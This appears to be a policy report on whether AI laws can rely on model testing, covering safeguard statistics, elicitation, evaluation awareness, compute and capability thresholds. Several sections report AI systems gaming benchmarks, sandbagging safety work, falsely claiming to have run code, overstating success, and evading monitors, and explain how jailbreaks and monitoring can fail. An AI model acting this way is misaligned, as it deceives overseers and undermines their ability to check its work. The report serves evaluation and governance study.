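The SQuAD results show a conflict that any detailed rule would have to settle. If all developers must use the same prompt, their scores are easy to compare, but the prompt may suit some models badly and understate what they can do. If testers tailor the prompt to each model, the test measures each model's ability more fairly, but a difference in scores may then reflect the testers' skill or patience.

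NIST addresses this in NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests. It released a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge", and it asked readers which practices in the draft were already established. The guide's design principles are comparability, external validity and cost control, which can conflict. For example, a fixed prompt makes results easier to compare, but prompts like those real users write improve external validity, and tailoring a prompt to each model takes time and computation.

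*Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the network of institutes under its new name), builds on NIST's draft and offers a partial solution. Testers should always mark answers with the same criteria and graders. How strictly they should standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. They should keep everything else fixed when testing whether one prompt works better than another, but look for the conditions that bring out a model's best performance when measuring what it is capable of.

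A tester who tailors the prompt by trying fifty versions and reporting the best result may have found one that happens to suit those questions. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into separate sets, with a handful for exploration, typically 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported score. It describes these shares as a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark could use a smaller share for tuning.

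Dividing the questions makes the final score less precise. Of VirusLab's 500 questions, only 100 to 150 would remain for that score, and the margin of error at a score of 50% would grow from about 4 points to between 8 and 10. The fairer test would need several times as many questions to match the fixed test's precision.

For dangerous abilities, the score from a tailored prompt is more relevant than the score from a fixed one, because a determined attacker would also look for the prompt that works best. But a developer whose model must stay below a limit has little reason to look hard for that prompt. A rule could require both scores. An inspector can repeat the fixed-prompt test and compare the results across companies. For the tailored prompt, the rule could set a minimum amount of tuning and require a record of every setting the developer tried and discarded. If the tailored prompt did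 no better than the fixed one, the regulator would have grounds to ask how much effort went into it, or to use its own access to the model to tune a prompt itself.

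## Whether testing can rule out a dangerous ability or a failing safeguard

A model that carries out a dangerous task in a test can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because someone with a better prompt, more attempts or different tools might have succeeded. A developer that must show a risk is low has to make a claim about the worst case, and test results only cover what the testers tried. Safeguards raise the same problem, since testers can show that one fails but can't try every way of getting past it.

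### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers attack a safeguard 300 times and never get past it. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a safeguard never fails in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure the bound is 1%, and a safeguard that fails 1% of the time would let through 10,000 of a million attempts. Testers would need three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

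The rule assumes that the checker detects every success. If it detects only a share *s* of them, the bound rises to about 3/(*n* × *s*), so missing half of the successes doubles the bound.

It also assumes that later attempts resemble the trials, and this assumption is usually the one that fails. Suppose a safeguard fails only when a request has a rare format that testers use once in 10,000 attempts. The testers have a 97% chance of finishing 300 trials without getting past the safeguard. But once one user discovers the format and shares it, nearly every attempt could succeed. The assumption also fails when users try harder than the testers or learn from each failed attempt. Running more trials reduces ordinary sampling error but may not reduce this error, because the same testers tend to repeat the same ideas.

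The wording of a result therefore matters. Developers usually publish their tests in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively. It says the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. This careful wording describes the result of a search, so an official who wants to know whether such a jailbreak exists also has to know who searched, for how long and with what help.

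### Drawing out a model's full ability

Testers try to bring out a model's full ability by rewriting the instructions, letting the model reason for longer, allowing more attempts, giving it better tools or training it further on the task. The best score is a minimum estimate of the model's ability on those tasks, since an attacker may know a method the testers didn't try.

The size of the shortfall is hard to predict. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Li and colleagues searched a pool of 20 questions for the combination that worked best with each model, whereas a 2025 study had asked every model the same five questions. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

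The fixed questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, a large error given that only 0.13 separated the best of the study's 12 models from the worst. Yet GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from tailored questions. The improvement levelled off at about five to seven questions, which suggests that this method could draw out no more of the ability, though another method might. More effort doesn't always help, as the national institutes found when they doubled their agents' text budget and got almost no extra successes.

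Poor tools can also hide an ability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model, which a developer could fix without changing the model. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model is below its higher threshold for biological risk, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a model that crosses it.

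Limited time also restricts what testing can rule out. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days to assess whether it could automate AI research, whereas users have access for as long as the model stays on the market.

A law could require developers to report how the score changed as they put more work into elicitation. A score that was still rising when the tests stopped would be poor evidence of low risk. A score that had levelled off would be better evidence, but only for the methods the developer used.

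### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation becomes harder if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. A model's ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family.

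These scores come from asking the models directly, so they probably overstate what a model would detect unprompted. They also depend on the model answering honestly, which nobody has verified. The real conversations came from public sources and may differ from a developer's traffic. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations, enough to change the ranking.

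A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to a regulator only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does conflicts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with or without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect holds up elsewhere, a test that Fable 5.2 can easily recognise as a test could understate its cheating rate about fivefold.

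However, Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites this result alongside another study, which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Both findings could be true if the effect of recognising a test is recent or varies between models. Stated awareness is also an incomplete measure, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

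Anthropic uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text to look for signs that the model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found this awareness linked to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the audit's results for the effect of awareness.

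Whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse is far from obvious. In some transcripts of an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found internal signs that the model saw the situation as a fake test of whether it would refuse, yet it complied. In others it showed the same signs and behaved well. Recognising a test can also inflate a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model was supposed to find obscure information on the web, but instead worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

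For tests of dangerous abilities, the greater worry is that a model will deliberately underperform, which is often called sandbagging. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research tasks.

Anthropic checks for sandbagging by having another model read a sample of transcripts. For Mythos 5.1, it sampled 500 transcripts from tests of chemical and biological abilities and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of all the chemical and biological transcripts and 1% of the cybersecurity ones could still contain sandbagging that the grader would catch. The bigger uncertainty is how much sandbagging the grader would miss, because a model that deliberately gives a plausible wrong answer may look just like one that doesn't know the right answer.

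Evaluators can report signs that a model is aware of being tested next to its score, as both Li and colleagues and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommend. But the network describes measuring awareness that a model doesn't state as an open line of research, so a law could require the disclosure but not yet a standard correction to the score. A law would also need to cover tests that produce no verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (whether its behaviour matches its developer's intentions) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

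### Measuring the strength of a safeguard

Testers usually express the strength of a safeguard as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past it. This rate isn't a standard unit of measurement, because it depends on how hard the attackers try, what they ask for and who decides whether they succeeded.

A hypothetical example shows how much the figure can vary. Suppose a safeguard lets through a harmful answer to 4% of mild requests and 0.4% of severe ones, that a quarter of those answers contain anything usable, and that each attempt is independent.

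| Requests and judge | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mild requests, any harmful answer counts | 4% | 87% |
| Mild requests, only usable answers count | 1% | 39% |
| Severe requests, any harmful answer counts | 0.4% | 18% |
| Severe requests, only usable answers count | 0.1% | 5% |

One developer could truthfully report 0.1% and another 87% for the same safeguard. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the figures in the right-hand column would probably be higher in practice.

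Ulurmak and Kurban's review of 373 studies lists the same sources of variation: the assumed attacker, the number of attempts, the judge and the settings of the defence. Public benchmarks partly standardise these, but Ulurmak and Kurban found no single broad protocol in their sources that all the leading developers follow. They recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance.

A developer can also choose whether to test the model alone or the whole product, including the filters and standing instructions that the company adds. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic found that the model handled these requests better with the safety instructions used on the company's website. In Fable 5.1, some filters pass a blocked conversation to a different model, so a test of the full product partly measures that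 second model.

A safeguard can also block harmless requests, which its success rate doesn't count. A filter that blocked every question about biology would have a perfect score but make the product useless to biologists. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters still block some harmless work because the company chose a wider safety margin. A useful measure would therefore include both the harmless requests blocked and the harmful ones let through.

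Other industries have solved a similar problem by standardizing the test conditions. Burglary-resistant safes are rated by how many minutes they withstand skilled testers with specified tools. A regulator could likewise set the number of expert hours, a confidential set of requests and the marking criteria for testing a model. The results would allow comparisons between developers, but they would be of little use in predicting how a model would withstand an attacker with more time. New ways of attacking models also appear faster than new ways of breaking into safes.

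There is little official guidance on adversarial testing of safeguards. The network of national institutes left such testing out of its best-practice document, though it tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and any attempts to bypass them.

### The argument that behavioural tests cannot be enough

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply these difficulties to the law in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that behavioural assurance, meaning evidence from what a model does, mainly in evaluations and red-teaming, cannot prove that a model has no hidden objectives, will resist developing towards loss of control or has only limited catastrophic abilities. They accept such evidence for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of an ability.

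Their main reason is that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same results as a model without it. If both would certainly pass, a pass shouldn't change an official's estimate of how likely the model is to have the property. This is valid for a model that can recognise every test and conceal the property perfectly, but a model that conceals it imperfectly will sometimes fail, so passing a variety of tests is still some evidence that a model lacks the property.

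The paper, published in May 2026, classifies 21 governance instruments, including statutes, guidelines, company frameworks and one vetoed bill, to see how far governments rely on such evidence. For each instrument, it compares how much access to the model the accepted evidence assumes with how much independent evaluators usually get. The scale runs from asking the model questions, through reading documents and partial access to its internals, to full access and finally state inspection.

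- Green means evaluators already have enough access.
- Amber means they could verify part of the claim, or could do so under special access arrangements.
- Red means the claim requires access that evaluators don't have at scale.

In the full table, sixteen instruments are amber, including Article 55 and the Code of Practice. Three are red: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. Singapore's testing framework is part green and part amber because tests can support most of its claims. A United Nations resolution has no colour.

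The colours are less reliable than the argument behind them. Article 55 and SB 53 have the same access code but different colours, because Seth and Sankarapu read SB 53 as requiring claims about hidden objectives and loss of control that behaviour and documents can't verify. The statute actually requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. They also write that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, although it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal texts, and say the coding is partly a matter of judgement.

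Article 55 doesn't literally require developers to prove that a dangerous ability or a failing safeguard is absent. They can assess and mitigate systemic risks while admitting uncertainty. The paper's objection applies when a developer or regulator treats a test that finds no problem as proof that none exists. To prevent this, its first two recommendations are that legal texts state what tests can establish, and that they set different standards of evidence for measurable limits and for the absence of hidden properties.

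Their third recommendation is to add evidence from inside the model. In a proposed pilot, a developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons, and support it with three kinds of analysis:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a concept in the model's internal activity.
- Activation patching replaces part of that activity to see whether the behaviour changes.
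- A comparison from before and after safety training checks whether the relevant structure emerged during that training.

An independent evaluator would repeat the analyses on sealed hardware that keeps the model's weights secret, using a fixed amount of computing and pass marks set beforehand. For example, the probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95. The evaluator would publish the result whether or not the claim held up.

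Seth and Sankarapu want to add this to the voluntary access that developers already give outside evaluators before release, rather than have the law require it in the near term, because the methods are immature. They estimate that probes and smaller patching experiments are practical on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but that full patching on models above 405 billion is not yet feasible in secure hardware. If the pilot fails, they think governments should narrow the claims that they ask developers to support. The paper is therefore an argument against writing behavioural or internal tests into law as proof of safety for now.

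### What other evidence can add

Inspecting a model's internals answers the objection most directly, because a probe might detect a property that the model hides from testers. In one 2025 laboratory experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, 100,000 answers would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag about 97 of those together with 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A developer might also train a model in a way that stops it from triggering the probe without making it safer, and a probe built from known examples may miss a new kind of deception.

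Anthropic uses internal inspection to investigate suspicious behaviour. In one transcript, Mythos 5.1 told a user that its new game strategy had won "in my runs", while the internal readout indicated that the model had never run anything. The examples came from an early version of the model, mostly in transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they show that the tools can find hidden states but not how often the tools miss them. In the EU, access is now less of an obstacle than in Seth and Sankarapu's classification, because the Commission can ask to inspect a model's internal state, but it lacks an agreed method for interpreting what it finds.

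Monitoring after release is more mature, and it avoids the question of whether a test resembles real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. It found that about 2% contained severe cases of agents overstating their success, and about 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored inside the company. Anthropic's rate isn't comparable with the paper's, because they cover different behaviour and one session can contain many completions.

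Monitoring large volumes of real use can give much tighter bounds than a laboratory test, but only for behaviour that the monitor detects. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without being detected by the monitor. The model succeeded in 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning and in about 25% when it couldn't. Monitoring can't prevent the first disaster, and a developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor most of the use.

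The third kind of evidence is a structured safety argument, often called a safety case. The developer states a claim, such as that the risk from a misaligned model is low, and sets out the evidence and assumptions behind it. The argument may rest on controls, for example by assuming that the model is untrustworthy and showing that limits on its permissions would still prevent serious harm. Reviewers can challenge the argument's weakest step instead of arguing about a single score.

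Developers and evaluators have begun to do this, but outside review is still limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 also relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

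Developers can at least revise such arguments when new evidence arrives. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A law could require every developer to list in advance the assumptions in its safety argument and to reopen the argument when an incident contradicts one of them. An inspector could check whether the developer had done both without deciding which test of the model was best.

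## Whether a number can decide which models are covered or too risky

Not every developer can be expected to write a full safety argument, so the law has to say which models are covered. It may also have to say how much risk is too much. Lawmakers can do either with a threshold, which they can set on one of three quantities:

- training compute: how much calculation went into the model;
- capability: what the model can do;
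- risk: how likely the model is to cause harm, and how severe that harm would be.

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but it is the weakest indicator of harm. Lawmakers' real concern is risk, which nobody can yet measure well.

### Estimating training compute

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the AI Act's presumption: a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. These are single calculations, such as one multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate the total. For some large language models, the approximation is

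*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

For two models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the results are:

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the threshold;
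- 120 billion parameters: 6 × (120 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it.

The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of them, so their developers would overestimate by counting them all.

Developers can also multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. By the guidelines' figures, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed would reach the threshold in about 23 days.

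Under the guidelines, developers can use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. The larger model's true total could then be between 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the smaller one's would be at most 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it would cover neither model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used the same threshold. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that the lower European threshold covers more models.

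### What counts as training

The formula covers one round of training on a fixed set of text, but developers now do much more. The guidelines' general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list of what to count infeasible because the methods change quickly.

| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|
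| Generating synthetic training data | Yes, including discarded data, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Training a larger model whose outputs then teach a smaller one (distillation) | No |
| Updating the model by reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | No |
| Further training by the same developer after release | Yes, because it is legally still the same model |
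| Longer reasoning or more attempts when people use the model | No, because this is not training |

Whether a model is covered can depend on synthetic data. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model uses another model of the same size to generate 30 trillion tokens, and includes the best tenth of them in its 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the data adds 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and brings the total to 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This puts the model above the threshold, although its size and the amount of training data haven't changed. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the total would go back to 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

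Distillation has the opposite effect. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. It may have gained much of its knowledge from a far larger model, but the compute used to train that model doesn't count. The developer only has to add the compute used to generate any private training data.

The guidelines are less clear about reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores and is adjusted to score better. The adjustments clearly count, and the attempts probably do too, either as private synthetic data or under the general rule, but the guidelines don't list them separately. Since a model may make many attempts for each adjustment, two developers could do the same training and report quite different totals.

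A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the company could use up to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> without taking on those duties. That is twice the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained from scratch. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Neither limit would cover a company that trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, because this takes very little compute.

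### The case for and against a compute threshold

Compute is useful mainly because developers know it early, whereas capability tests need at least a partly trained model. Developers have to reserve the chips before training, so the guidelines expect them to estimate total compute before they start. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

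The law also allows mistakes to be corrected in both directions. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence and can't rely on safeguards. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the European Commission FAQ says that autonomy or the ability to use tools can be decisive. These corrections take staff time, so they work best if the threshold is roughly right for most models.

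The main objection is that compute is a poor guide to harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues that regulators fall back on compute and model size because these are among the few features that all uses of a general-purpose model share. It also argues that rules based on them are broad but shallow.

Compute is also becoming a worse guide to capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If that rate continued after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, then by December 2026 a developer could match the performance of a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations using only about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup>. This figure is an extrapolation, and the 95% interval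 gives a range of 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

Lawmakers have to decide what the threshold is for before they can decide whether to raise or lower it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this isn't a fixed level. As the leading models improve, a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations falls further behind them, which is a reason to raise the threshold. It needs to rise if it should pick out the leading models, but fall if it should pick out models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because that ability doesn't become less dangerous when better models appear.

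Governments have mostly argued for raising the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that it can do so without new legislation.

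Even so, the Commission has been slow to act. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an internal document gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to cross it within months. The Commission's online text of Article 51 still gives 10<sup>25</sup>. The delay weakens the argument that detailed numbers are safe because officials can easily update them.

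### Prediction error as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

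loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*<sub>i</sub>,

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *n* is the number of tokens. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids one weakness of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. But it has fallen very unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

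At the old rate, models would have taken about four and a half years to reach a limit set 0.1 below the current loss, but at the new rate they would take less than eight months. Regulators that review their thresholds every two years could easily miss when models reach the limit. These estimates are based on one company's models and a few months of the faster trend.

How the acceleration affects the case for compute thresholds depends on its cause. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks Cotra and colleagues should have considered the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If much of the improvement came from using more compute, a compute threshold would have captured it. If it came mainly from better algorithms, the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is going out of date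 faster than Ho and colleagues' estimate suggests. OpenAI's loss figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

Loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own loss curve in response to Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but says that any system of limits based on it would have to make up for this and other drawbacks. The omission is large, because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

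A legal limit on loss would also require measuring every model on the same text, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. OpenAI measured loss on its own unpublished code. A regulator would have to choose a text for all developers, keep it secret and check that none of them had trained on it.

### How developers define a dangerous capability

Capability thresholds avoid these problems by referring directly to what a model can do. The Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable levels of systemic risk in terms of capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all describe a level at which a model could help relatively unskilled people cause mass harm. The table paraphrases their 2025 versions.

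| Developer | Who would get help | What the help would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and to deploy it |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Enable them to create a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021 |
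| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Provide uplift in set scenarios that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale |

The same model could meet one of these definitions and not another, even though they are worded similarly. A model that helped a novice produce a pathogen but not release it might reach OpenAI's level and not Anthropic's. Because OpenAI's baseline is 2021, a new model could reach its level even if it added nothing to what existing chatbots offer. Google DeepMind's definition depends on expected harm, so it is partly a risk threshold. None of the three definitions specifies how much help is "significant", "meaningful" or "severe".

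An outsider would struggle to tell when a model had crossed any of these levels, and sometimes the developer can't tell either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant level. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. Both decisions were sensible but depended on the company's willingness to act without proof. A law that applied only once a model had demonstrably crossed the level would not have required either.

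Adding a number wouldn't necessarily help. If the threshold were a doubling of novices' odds of success in the laboratory, Active Site's trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. xAI did set a number in its 2025 framework, where it said its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. An outsider with the list of requests could check this, but the number measures how well the safeguards work rather than how dangerous the model is, and the result depends heavily on which requests are on the list.

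The levels for AI research are even harder to check from outside. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, one sign of the highest level is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Although this sign is numerical, checking it requires the company's internal records and agreement on what counts as a generation.

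METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test of what outsiders can establish, because the evaluators had unusual access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about it. The Commission could use its powers of access to see redacted evidence, but its officials would still have to interpret the same ambiguous material.

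### Setting a limit on risk itself

Other industries have numerical limits on risk. Regulators expect catastrophic failures in large passenger aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, though as a guide for its decisions and not as a strict limit.

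Engineers estimate an aircraft's failure rate by measuring how often each part fails and combining the results, rather than by observing a billion flight hours before approval. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

This calculation works badly for AI safeguards, because their failures are rarely independent. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, and the model would answer 1% of them without the filter. If the failures were independent, one dangerous request in 10,000 would get through. If the same trick defeated both safeguards, one in 100 would. Attackers look for such tricks, a problem engineers don't face with metal fatigue in aircraft.

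In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain how AI developers could still use risk thresholds. For example, a threshold might be that a model must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. For now, they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

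A simple calculation shows how difficult the second step is. The added risk per year is roughly

*a* × *s*,

where *a* is the number of attempted attacks per year and *s* is how much the model increases each attempt's chance of success. Suppose lawmakers accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. If there is one attempt every ten years, the model may raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. If there is one attempt every year, it may raise it by only 0.01 points. The permitted capability therefore changes tenfold with a number that nobody knows.

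Researchers couldn't measure such a small increase either. If 5% of novices would succeed without the model, a trial would need about 745,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points.

Expert forecasts can supply the missing estimate, but they are a weak basis for a legal limit. In the survey about Active Site's trial, the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outbreak ranged from 0.2% to 0.7%, depending on which trial result the forecasters considered. A limit of 0.5% would fall within that range, and there is no record of past AI-assisted outbreaks to check the estimates against.

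Later proposals try to make risk limits usable despite this uncertainty. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer first decide how much risk it will tolerate and then translate this into pairs of indicators. One indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, measures the danger. The other states how strong the safeguards must be once the model reaches that score. An inspector could check both, although experts would still have to judge which score matches the tolerated risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) accepts that data is limited and recommends aiming for thresholds that are good rather than perfect.

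Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. How many expected deaths a society will accept in return for a technology's benefits is a political question, and legislators could answer it before anyone can measure a model's risk precisely. Developers currently choose both the acceptable risk and the test for it. If legislators set the acceptable risk, developers would have to show how their capability levels follow from it, including their assumptions about the number of attackers.

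## Which documentation duties can be met and checked

Documentation duties mostly require developers to report facts about how they built a model, such as how many chips they used or which websites they copied. A developer can report these facts even if it can't say how dangerous the model is, so documentation duties avoid many of the problems of testing. Lawmakers can judge each duty by asking whether the developer holds the information, whether every developer could state it in the same form, and whether an outsider could verify it.

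| Duty | Does the developer hold the information? | Is there a common form? | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training process | Yes | Partly | Largely, with access to the model and the training logs |
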